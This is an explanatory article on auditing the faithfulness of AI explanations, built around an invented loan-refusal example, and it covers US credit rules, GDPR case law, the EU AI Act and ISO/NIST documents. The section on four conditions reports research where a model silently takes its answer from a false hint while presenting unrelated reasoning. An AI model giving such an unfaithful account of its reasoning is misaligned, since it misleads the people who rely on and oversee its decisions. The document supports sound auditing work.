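# Auditing whether AI explanations are faithful, and how such audits relate to ISO/IEC 23894

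## What a faithful explanation is

An AI system that helps to decide on a loan, a job application or a diagnosis may come with an explanation, such as a list of factors, a chart or a few sentences giving the reasons for the decision. An explanation audit is a documented check, by someone who did not produce the explanation, of whether those reasons are the ones that produced the decision. The auditor looks for the decision drivers (anything in the input or the system that made a difference to the decision) and compares them with the stated reasons. The international standard ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), describes a process for managing AI risks, and organisations can use an auditor's findings in that process. Its clauses cover identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks but provide no tests for explanations,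 so the auditor has to take these from machine learning research.

### One loan decision and four kinds of explanation

An invented lender uses a model to score applicants and declines anyone who scores below zero. A baseline applicant, with a neutral value for every factor, scores 1.0. For one applicant, the model adds four contributions to that 1.0, each the amount by which one factor moves the score from the baseline.

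| Item | Effect on the score | Listed in the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline applicant | 1.0 | |
| Debt ratio | −1.5 | yes |
| Postcode | −1.0 | no |
| Short employment | −0.3 | yes |
| Savings | +0.2 | no |
| Total | −1.6 | |

The lender declines the application and sends a notice giving two reasons, debt ratio and short employment. The notice doesn't mention savings, which is expected because they helped the applicant. But the lender also left out postcode, which counted against the applicant more than three times as much as short employment did.

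The four contributions form a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. Because this model only adds, anyone who can see its parameters can read the numbers off. A model whose features interact in complicated ways contains no such list, so a separate method has to compute one from the finished model. The result is called a post-hoc explanation, and LIME and SHAP are two methods that produce them.

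*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which examines how a model behaves near a single input. LIME makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image, and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple weighted sum to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights in the sum are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates the original model f around the input x, πₓ is the weighting by closeness, and Ω measures how complicated g is. The Ω term should interest an auditor because it means LIME deliberately gives up some accuracy to keep the explanation readable.

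*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposes SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the whole difference between a model's prediction and its average prediction among the features. SHAP reveals the features one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. When features interact, the order matters. Suppose a model subtracts one point only if debt is high and employment is short, and the comparison is with an applicant to whom neither applies. Whichever fact is revealed second gets the full −1. SHAP averages over all possible orders, so each fact gets −0.5.

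A model that only adds up weighted features needs no such averaging. Lundberg and Lee show that if the features are independent, the contribution of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), which is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If every percentage point of debt ratio took 0.1 off the lender's score, the debt ratio of an applicant fifteen points above the average would contribute the −1.5 shown in the table. SHAP would therefore return the values in the table for this model, provided that the baseline applicant is the average one.

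A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input that would have changed the decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and would have got one on £45,000. Several counterfactuals can be true at once, as they are for the invented applicant, who would have got the loan with a score of 0.2 if debt ratio and employment had been at their baseline values, and with a score of 0.9 if debt ratio and postcode had been. Wachter and colleagues point out that counterfactuals describe how a decision depends on outside facts, not the model's internal logic. They count this as an advantage, since the applicant learns what to change without having to understand machine learning. It also lets the lender choose a true explanation that omits postcode.

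Lenders in the United States send lists of principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9*, which interprets the rules on credit notices, advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant. It allows a lender to give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. One method it accepts for choosing the reasons is to pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of all applicants. Another uses the average of applicants who scored at or just above the passing mark. Both methods compare the applicant with a baseline, much as SHAP does, and changing the baseline can change the list. If the baseline applicant in the example represents the lender's average, a list of two reasons would be debt ratio and postcode.

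Finally, a language model can write an explanation as text, either as a chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) or as a justification after the answer. This text can include a ranking of factors or a counterfactual, or it can read like a loan officer's memo. Its fluency is not evidence that the decision was computed the way the text describes.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports which factors drove the decision and how they did so. It is plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction follows Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, who object that researchers often conflate the two. They give the example of a system whose explanations come from a separate component trained on explanations written by people. The component learns to produce the kind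 of reasons a person would give, so its output tends to be plausible, but nothing in the training makes it faithful.

Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome, worse than an obviously poor one, because a judge who finds the reasons convincing has little cause to look further.

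Auditors therefore cannot use the easiest procedure, which is to show explanations to experts and ask whether they are good. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, because a person who could recognise a faithful explanation by reading it would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject user performance as evidence. In their thought experiment, a system highlights words in a text to show what the model relied on, but it highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, so a user study would correctly find the system useful even though none of its highlights reflect how the model works.

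Faithfulness also differs from truth about the world. Herrera's (2025) survey of explanation for language models, *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, treats truthfulness, or agreement with external facts and the source material, as a separate dimension. For example, the explanation "This applicant's debt ratio is high, and high debt makes default more likely" could be true, and any banker might accept it, even if the model had ignored debt ratio altogether. An auditor would then have to reject it as unfaithful.

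### Four conditions

"Correctly reports the decision drivers" is still too vague to test. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) breaks faithfulness down into four conditions. These conditions were written for chains of thought, but most of what they require also applies to other explanations. The underlying idea is that an explanation should be a correct causal abstraction of the computation, meaning a simplified causal account that keeps the parts that matter. A chain of thought can meet that standard without reporting every internal step.

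Causal relevance requires that each stated step affect the outcome. If a step can be replaced with its negation without changing the answer, the step did not help produce that answer.

Causal dependence requires that the conclusion rest on the stated reasoning. Barez and colleagues illustrate how this can fail with a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 30 cm. If the question includes a false hint that the three sides sum to 32 cm, a model may work through the correct steps but take 32 from the hint without mentioning it. The steps then appear to have produced an answer that came from the hint.

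A complete explanation must include all the critical causes, and the reasoning in a sound one must meet the relevant standards, such as those of logic or the law.

The lender's notice does well on the first two of these. Debt ratio and short employment are both relevant because they lowered the score. The decision also depended on them, since the applicant would have passed if both had been at baseline. A test of only the stated reasons would therefore find nothing wrong. But the notice is incomplete because it omits postcode, the second-largest cause of the refusal.

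Postcode is a decision driver, even though resetting it alone to its baseline value leaves the score at −0.6 and the applicant would still have failed. No single factor reverses this decision when reset. If that ruled out postcode, it would also rule out short employment and debt ratio, which leaves the score at −0.1 when reset alone. The factors work in combination. Once debt ratio is at baseline, resetting postcode as well raises the score from −0.1 to 0.9, which reverses the decision.

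Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not a strict requirement, because a model can reason incorrectly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. These statements are hard to reconcile, and the first is better suited to an audit. If soundness were necessary, an explanation that accurately reported a bad reason would count as unfaithful, and a lender could improve its result by replacing that reason with a more respectable one. It is better for an auditor to test relevance, dependence and completeness, and to report unsound reasoning as a finding about the model.

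### Bad reasons and partial faithfulness

To create a model that made predictions for a bad reason, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in front of snow and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, regardless of the animal. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier, and twelve mentioned snow or background as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME explanations of the same predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

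The sample is small, and the same students answered both times with no comparison group, so some of the change may come from looking a second time. Still, the explanation was useful precisely because it faithfully reported a reason that nobody would accept. The researchers could be confident that it was faithful because they had deliberately trained the model to rely on snow. An auditor of a loan model in use has no known answer to check the explanation against.

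Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the full description of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use this point to argue against yes-or-no verdicts. An explanation approximates the model, and an approximation loses information, so the two will disagree on some inputs. A determined critic can always find such an input, so every method would fail a yes-or-no test. Jacovi and Goldberg propose judging faithfulness by degree instead. A method might be faithful enough when the model judges the sentiment of film reviews but not when it answers questions, or faithful enough for certain groups of similar inputs. They leave open how to measure the degree.

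Ribeiro and colleagues provide an early example of a graded result. They trained classifiers that used at most ten features for any one product review, so that they knew which features were in use. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of those features for both types of classifier, on reviews of books and of DVDs. This is a strong result for completeness on simple models, but it does not establish that LIME gave the features the right weights or that it would do as well on a model that nobody can read directly.

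How faithful an explanation needs to be depends on its use. In the loan case, most people would accept a notice that omits a factor worth −0.05, but it is hard to excuse one that omits a factor worth −1.0 while listing another worth only −0.3.

### The model, the explanation method and the notice

People who complain about "the explanation" often confuse three things that an audit can examine. In the example, the model turned the application into a score of −1.6, the explanation method produced the four contributions, and the notice gave the applicant two reasons. Any of the three can contain an error, and the remedy depends on which one does.

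The error in the example is in the notice. The contributions were correct, but a rule or an employee left postcode out, so a better explanation method would not have helped. Whether the lender should use postcodes at all is a question about the model. A lawyer or fairness reviewer can take it up once a faithful explanation shows that the model uses them.

A fault in the method is harder to notice, because a lender can copy the contributions into its letters accurately and still give false reasons. LIME draws its altered copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) reports that the fitting involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. The method also sometimes cannot express the true reason. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro. An explanation based on which image patches are present or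 absent cannot account for this classification, because every patch has the sepia tone.

An auditor should therefore record which objects the audit compared. Checking the notice against the method's output is simple clerical work, and it would have caught the missing postcode. But this check can show that the notice is faithful to the model only if someone has also tested the method. When a language model writes the reasons for its own decision, there is no separate method, so the auditor has to test the text against the model directly.

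### The parts of an audit

An audit begins by restating the explanation as a claim that could turn out to be false. The words "debt ratio" on a lender's notice are too vague to test. A testable claim would be "Debt ratio and short employment each lowered the score, and no other factor lowered it by more than either of them." Human judgement is appropriate at this step, because someone has to decide what the lender's words commit the lender to.

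The auditor then runs a test that would expose the claim if it were false. The test is usually a perturbation, a deliberate change to an input to see whether the output changes. When the auditor replaces the applicant's postcode with its baseline value, the score rises by 1.0, from −1.6 to −0.6. The same replacement for short employment raises the score by only 0.3, so the claim is false.

How much the auditor can learn from the test depends on their access to the model. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough here if the output is the score. If the lender's system returns only "approved" or "declined", changing the postcode alone doesn't change the output, so the auditor has to change the debt ratio at the same time to reveal the postcode's effect. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and alter the model's parameters and internal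 activity, and so could read the weight on postcode directly.

One applicant's case is enough to show that one notice was incomplete, but an auditor needs many declined applications to show that the lender routinely leaves out postcode. Those applications must cover the different kinds of applicant the lender turns down, because an explanation method can be faithful for some inputs and not for others.

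The verdict then depends on how the result compares with a threshold that the parties set before the test. For this lender, the result might be the share of notices that omit a factor with more weight than one they list, and the threshold would be the maximum share the lender had agreed to.

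## What laws and standards require an explanation to state

An auditor tests an explanation against a claim, and that claim depends partly on the rule that required the organisation to explain its decision. Some rules require the reasons that actually produced the decision, while others allow any reasons that would support it. The hypothetical lender's notice, which listed debt ratio and short employment but left out postcode, breaks some rules and satisfies others.

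### Refusals of credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires lenders to give refused applicants the reasons for the decision, or to tell them they can ask for those reasons. Section 1002.9(b)(2) of Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender cannot just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

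The official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) contains the wording that matters most to an auditor. The reasons a lender states must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may state only factors that the system scored, and it may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. These rules apply even if the applicant cannot see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. In the CFPB's example, a lender must disclose the age of a car if the system counted it.

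This comes close to a legal duty of faithfulness but is narrower, because lenders need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. An auditor applying Regulation B can check whether the listed factors were the principal ones, but cannot fault a lender for omitting their direction or weights.

Which reasons count as "principal" depends partly on which of the CFPB's two baselines the lender chooses. Comparing the applicant with the average of all applicants puts debt ratio and postcode on the list. The lender may instead use the average of applicants who only just pass. If they also tend to come from the penalised postcodes, and pass because the rest of their record is better, postcode may drop off the list.

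| Factor | This applicant | Average of those who just pass | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −1.5 | −0.3 | 1.2 |
| Postcode | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Employment | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.4 |
| Savings | +0.2 | 0.0 | none |

Added to the baseline of 1.0, the averages in the third column give a score of exactly zero, which is a pass. Compared with the people averaged in that column, the applicant fell furthest behind on debt ratio and employment, the two factors in the notice. So the notice that looked incomplete follows a method the CFPB accepts, even though the model hasn't changed and postcode still lowered the score by a full point.

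An auditor can deal with this by writing the lender's method into the claim. For example, it is true that "debt ratio and employment are the factors on which this applicant fell furthest below those who just passed", but false that they lowered the score most. The auditor should also check that the lender fixed its method in advance, because a lender that switched methods could choose one that kept postcode off the list. The CFPB also allows any other method that produces "substantially similar" results, but it doesn't say how to measure similarity.

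Many lenders combine a score with human judgement. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but a loan officer refuses the loan, the notice must give reasons from the officer's review, even if the model scored the same factors. If the score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. An auditor who changed only the model's inputs would learn nothing about the officer's reasons. If a single fact, such as a declaration of bankruptcy, triggers automatic refusal, the notice must name that fact.

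The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender to disclose up to four key factors that lowered a credit score it has bought, or five if one of them is the number of inquiries on the applicant's report. The CFPB's position is that this disclosure does not satisfy ECOA, because those factors explain the score, while the applicant is entitled to the reasons for the refusal. If the checklist on a standard form does not include the factor that the lender used, the lender may not tick the nearest one.

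### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that lenders may not use complex algorithms if they then cannot give specific and accurate reasons, and that a lender's failure to understand its own model is no defence. In an endnote, the bureau described post-hoc explanations as approximations of a model and stated that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. This came close to requiring an audit of explanations, although the endnote named no test and cited no provision of law.

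The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, along with a later one on the use of the bureau's sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated in January 2026, lists no circular on AI or refusal notices among the guidance still in force.

The effect of withdrawing guidance depends on where the duty came from. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, notes in *Federal Agency Interpretation* that the bureau withdrew 67 documents because its policy was no longer to issue guidance, and that it did not question their content. The official interpretation of Regulation B still requires the stated reasons to be accurate. A lender that copies reasons from an untested SHAP calculation therefore still breaks the rule if they are wrong, but no guidance in force explicitly calls for checking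 them beforehand.

In 2026, the bureau changed Regulation B itself. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* describes three core changes in the rule, which was published on April 22. The rule removed liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a neutral-looking criterion, whatever the lender intended), narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricted special purpose credit programmes. Its effective date was July 21, according to the Government Accountability Office's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). None of the three changes concerns the statement of reasons, and the interpretation of that requirement still has the wording described above. The changes may not last, because the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community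 Development Corporations challenged them in federal court on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

A postcode can stand in for race. Under the amended regulation, the invented lender's use of a neutral factor like this is unlawful only if the factor works as a proxy that the lender designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people on a protected ground. The lender must still name postcode in the notice if it was a principal reason for the decision. An applicant who suspects discrimination now needs that information more, because intention is harder to prove than effect, and the applicant cannot begin to prove it without knowing that the model used postcode.

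States can add their own duties. Colorado's amended AI law will take effect on January 1, 2027. It will require banks to disclose their use of AI, show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct errors (Crosman, 2026, *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*). A list of all the data would include the postcode, but also savings and every item with a negligible effect, so on its own it would not tell the applicant which items mattered. The claim for an auditor to test is that the model used these items and no others.

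### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) similarly entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase on February 27, 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts the case of CK, a customer whom an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her credit standing too low. An Austrian court held, in a final decision, that the agency had neither given her the information the GDPR requires nor adequately explained why it could not. The Court of Justice was then asked what the agency had to tell her. It ruled that the agency must describe "the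 procedure and principles actually applied" so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Neither handing over the algorithm nor describing every step of the computation meets this standard.

"Actually applied" rules out an account of how an agency might reasonably have reached the same score. The invented lender's notice would fail because readers could not learn from it that the lender had used the postcode. The European standard also goes further than Regulation B by requiring that the person be able to understand how the data were used, as well as which data were used.

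However, the Court also said that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the person the extent to which a variation in her data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual explanation. The invented lender could choose a true counterfactual that leaves out postcode, and the applicant still could not tell which data the lender had used. The two passages of the judgment are consistent only if the counterfactual comes with an account of the data. An auditor would then have to test whether the stated change really reverses the decision and whether the account of the data is complete.

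The Court also ruled that if a company believes its explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side. The authority or court may therefore be able to check the explanation against material the applicant never sees, but the judgment does not prescribe a method.

### Three articles of the AI Act

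The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate provisions for the company that develops a high-risk system, the people who oversee it, and the person a decision affects.

Article 13 requires the provider, normally the developer, to make the system transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must be complete and correct, and must describe, "where applicable", the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. They must also state the accuracy of the output, but not of the explanation. A provider could therefore document a credit model's error rate and supply a chart of reasons with it without anyone having measured how often the chart is wrong.

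Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. An auditor can argue that a loan officer who reads an unfaithful explanation will misinterpret the output, and that a convincing but unfaithful explanation will encourage the over-reliance the article is meant to prevent. This is a good argument, but it is an inference, since the article sets no standard of accuracy for the tools. Article 9, on risk management, requires providers to test their systems but also contains no test for explanations.

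Article 86 of the Act requires a deployer to give an affected person, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This covers decisions based on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III includes scoring people's creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk through the separate list of regulated products in Annex I, so a patient often has no claim under Article 86. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR governs many credit decisions instead.

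Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be accurate. On a narrow reading, a deployer complies by sending a clear letter that a layperson finds meaningful, so the explanation only has to be plausible. The better reading is that a false account of the main elements of a decision does not explain that decision. Recital 171 supports this reading, since the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, and an applicant who receives the wrong reasons will contest the wrong things. Even then, "main elements" leaves room for argument about what a deployer may omit. The hypothetical lender would struggle to justify omitting the second-largest factor. It would also have to describe what the model did and what its staff did, which its notice does not do at all.

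The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start of the high-risk duties for systems in Annex III and August 2, 2027 for those in regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Papers written before the summer of 2026 still give the original dates. A credit model falls under Annex III, so its provider has until December 2027 to comply with Articles 13 and 14.

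It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain Articles 13 and 14 and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which had the general starting date of August 2, 2026. If the adopted postponement has the same scope, the right to an explanation has formally applied since then, but the classification rules it depends on have not. A lender could argue that no systems count as high-risk until December 2027, so the right does not cover any before then. An auditor should check the dates in the amended Article 113 before relying on Article 86. The GDPR right applies in the meantime.

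### Rationale and justification in ISO/IEC TS 6254

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but organisations use them to show that they have done what a law requires. The one that deals most directly with explanations is the technical specification ISO/IEC TS 6254, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (September 2025). Its introduction lists approaches that organisations can use to comply with regulatory requirements. The free preview ends after the definition of explainability, the property that lets a given human audience comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour. The definitions that follow therefore come from ISO/IEC's draft of March 2025, and the published wording may differ.

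The draft defines an *explanation* as the result of expressing a rationale or a justification in a way that humans can understand. A *rationale* is information, or an analysis of it, on which a system bases its decisions. A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes as having affected the system's decision process. A *justification* is information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose a given decision among the possible outcomes. A note adds that a justification involves no assumption about which causes affected the process.

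The invented lender's notice is an explanation in the draft's sense on two separate grounds, as a rationale and as a justification, even though it omits the second-largest reason for the decision. It is a rationale because the definition requires at least one cause, and the notice identifies two that did lower the score, debt ratio and short employment. It is a justification because those two factors alone bring the score from a baseline of 1.0 down to −0.8, which is enough for a refusal.

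A justification can be much further from the truth than this. Suppose the applicant missed two loan payments last year, the lender's written policy is to refuse anyone who has done so, and the model has no access to payment records. A letter that gives the missed payments as the reason meets the draft's definition of an explanation, because they are sufficient grounds for a refusal. But deleting the missed payments from the file would leave the score at −1.6. Regulation B forbids such a letter when the refusal came from the scoring system, since the lender may state only factors that the system scored. The letter also fails the European Court's test, because it does not describe the procedure actually applied. A lender that relied on the draft's definition for legal compliance could break the law in both places.

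The draft allows justifications because a reviewer who hears an appeal may care less about how the model reached its answer than about whether the refusal was defensible, and the missed payments would settle that. But using one word for both rationales and justifications is dangerous when the reader cannot tell them apart. An applicant who is given "missed payments" as the reason will assume that they caused the refusal. The simplest remedy is for the auditor to ask the organisation before testing whether each stated reason is a rationale or a justification, since only a rationale is a claim about the system that can be unfaithful.

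The draft also defines *behavioural accuracy*, which sounds like faithfulness but does not account for what caused a decision. It measures the "adequacy between the outcomes" to which an explanation leads and the decisions the system actually made. The notice does well on this measure too, because its two reasons lead to a refusal and the lender did refuse.

A second invented lender has a model that declines everyone from certain postcodes and uses no other information. Of its 1,000 applicants, 200 live in those postcodes, and those 200 are also the only applicants who have been in their jobs for less than a year. The lender gives "short employment" as the reason for every refusal. Applying that reason as a rule would reproduce all 1,000 decisions, even though it is the wrong cause for every refusal.

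The auditor could expose the error by changing the postcode on one declined application but not the employment record. The model would then approve the application, while the explanation would still imply a refusal. Behavioural accuracy is therefore of some use if the comparison includes altered applications as well as real ones. The draft's definition does not specify which applications to compare, and a lender that used only its own records would report a perfect result.

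The published contents list of ISO/IEC TS 6254 includes clause 7.4.2, "Evaluation of the explainability component". The clause itself is available only in the full document, which ISO sells for 204 Swiss francs. An auditor whose client claims to follow TS 6254 should read it first to find out whether the evaluation it describes concerns causes, decisions or user satisfaction. In the same list, ISO/IEC places completeness among the "properties of explanation needs", alongside the audience's expertise and the explanation's depth, which suggests that the required completeness varies with the reader. If so, the lender and the auditor have to agree on how complete an explanation a refused applicant needs.

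### Two older documents on the quality of explanations

ISO/IEC TR 24028, a 2020 technical report, distinguishes kinds of explanation more clearly than the TS 6254 draft does. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the 2020 text unchanged as *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Overview of Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence* (2022). A causal explanation describes how the system arrived at a result, an epistemic explanation describes the relationships in the world that make the result true, and a justificatory explanation gives the principles and standards that make it acceptable. The report gives the example of a credit algorithm that weighs gender heavily. Reporting that weight is a partial causal explanation, but it does not establish how gender relates to creditworthiness or what standard a lender could cite to defend using it.

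A letter from the invented lender could contain all three kinds. "Your debt ratio lowered your score" is causal, "people with high debts default more often" is epistemic, and "our policy is to lend only to people who can afford repayments" is justificatory. A faithfulness test applies only to the causal sentence, so the auditor has to identify that sentence before testing.

TR 24028 also has a short clause on measuring the quality of explanations, with three qualities to consider:

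- Continuity means that nearly identical cases get nearly equivalent explanations.
- Consistency means that if someone changes the model so that a feature contributes more, the explanation method does not give that feature a lower score than before.
- Selectivity means that the highest scores go to the features with the strongest effect, so that removing those features changes the output sharply.

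These properties are all sensible, but an explanation that leaves out postcode can have every one of them. A lender that sent every applicant the same two reasons would achieve perfect continuity. If the lender doubled the postcode penalty, a method that scored postcode at zero before and after the change would still be consistent, because the score did not fall. The explanation can also meet selectivity, because resetting debt ratio and employment to their baseline values turns the refusal into an approval, which most people would call a sharp change.

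Selectivity is still the most useful of the three to an auditor, because it tests what happens when something is changed. It would reveal the omission if the auditor also tried the pairs that the lender did not list, since resetting debt ratio and postcode raises the score further. But the clause does not require that comparison or set a threshold for "sharp". Continuity can count against a faithful explanation. If a model refuses everyone with a debt ratio above 45 per cent, two applicants at 44.9 and 45.1 per cent may be declined for different reasons, and their explanations ought to differ.

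*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (NISTIR 8312, 2021), by Phillips and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the document whose wording comes closest to faithfulness. Its principle of "explanation accuracy" requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for generating the output or accurately reflect the system's process. Phillips and colleagues distinguish this from decision accuracy. The explanation for a lending decision can be true or false regardless of whether the model correctly predicted repayment. They also treat explanation accuracy as separate from the requirement that a system deliver an explanation, which a system can meet with incorrect reasons.

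The missing payment records would clearly fail this principle. The notice that omits postcode is harder to judge, because Phillips and colleagues accept that a simple explanation may be enough for some audiences and may focus on the critical points. The lender could therefore present its two reasons as a simplification. Regulation B is firmer, since it lets a lender shorten the list but not drop a principal reason. NISTIR 8312 is voluntary and prescribes no test. When it was published, Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers were still developing ways to measure explanation accuracy, although measures of decision accuracy were well established.

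The table gives the position of each rule in late 2026. For TS 6254, the third column rests on the draft.

| Rule | Binding? | Are the actual reasons required? | Is a test prescribed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, with the CFPB's interpretation | Yes | Yes, the principal factors, but not how they acted | No |
| CFPB circular of 2022 | No, withdrawn in May 2025 | Yes | No, but lenders had to be able to validate post-hoc explanations |
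| GDPR, as interpreted in C-203/22 | Yes | Yes, the procedure and principles actually applied | No |
| AI Act, Article 13 | From December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (regulated products) | No, only information that helps deployers interpret the output | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Same dates as Article 13 | No, but overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, but the starting date is open to argument | Main elements of the decision, with no express standard of accuracy | No |
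| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | No | No, a justification is enough | Guidance document with a clause on evaluation |
| ISO/IEC TR 24028 | No | Only in a causal explanation, one of three kinds | No, three qualities without thresholds |
| NISTIR 8312 | No | Yes | No |

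## Testing feature-based explanations by changing the input

Machine learning research supplies the tests that these laws and standards leave out. In the most common kind, the auditor removes features from the input and checks how much the output changes. If an explanation correctly names the features that drove a decision, removing them should change the output a lot, and removing everything else should barely change it.

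### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this expectation into two measurements for models that classify texts. An explanation in their benchmark is a set of words, R, that supposedly led the model to its prediction. If p(x) is the probability the model gives that prediction for the text x, then:

- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without R)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(R alone)

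A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence when the words it cites are removed, and a low sufficiency score, because the model stays nearly as confident when given only those words. Both scores can be negative. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the cited words, which should make an auditor suspicious of the explanation.

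A loan model needs a value in every field, so an auditor removes a feature by replacing it with its baseline value rather than deleting it like a word from a text. Suppose the invented lender's software converts a score s into a probability of decline with the formula 1/(1 + eˢ), so a score of zero gives 0.5. The applicant's score of −1.6 gives 0.832. The table shows how far that probability falls for each pair of factors the lender could have named.

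| Pair of factors | Fall when removed (comprehensiveness) | Decision after removal | Fall when only these are kept (sufficiency) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio and postcode | 0.543 | approve | 0.014 |
| Debt ratio and short employment (the notice) | 0.382 | approve | 0.142 |
| Debt ratio and savings | 0.258 | decline | 0.258 |
| Postcode and short employment | 0.258 | decline | 0.258 |
| Postcode and savings | 0.142 | decline | 0.382 |
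| Short employment and savings | 0.014 | decline | 0.543 |

Debt ratio and postcode rank first on both measures, and the pair in the lender's notice ranks second. The auditor can see this only by scoring the pairs the lender did not choose, because a comprehensiveness of 0.382 looks reasonable by itself and no general threshold rules it out.

DeYoung and colleagues compared their explanations with words ranked at random. Doing better than random is a useful minimum, but the notice would meet it, since the average comprehensiveness of the six pairs is 0.266. For a short list of factors, it is better to compare with the best list of the same length.

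They also had people mark the words that supported each answer, so they could measure plausibility separately. On film reviews, they compared LIME with attention weights, the numbers inside a model that set how much of each word it passes on. The attention weights agreed better with the human markings (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is perfect), but LIME's words scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129, with 0.058 for random words). The gaps are modest and the models are old, but an auditor who used human agreement as a substitute for faithfulness could have picked the wrong method.

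When a method ranks every feature, someone has to choose how many to remove. DeYoung and colleagues averaged the result over several cut-offs, from the top 1 per cent of words to the top 50 per cent. This makes sense for a ranking, but in the loan case it would hide most of the difference between the two explanations. Averaged over the top one, two and three factors, comprehensiveness is 0.430 if employment comes second and 0.484 if postcode does. The gap shrinks from 0.161 at two factors to 0.054 because both rankings start with debt ratio and have the same top three factors, so they differ only when two are removed. An auditor testing a notice that gives two reasons should therefore remove two factors instead of averaging over several cut-offs.

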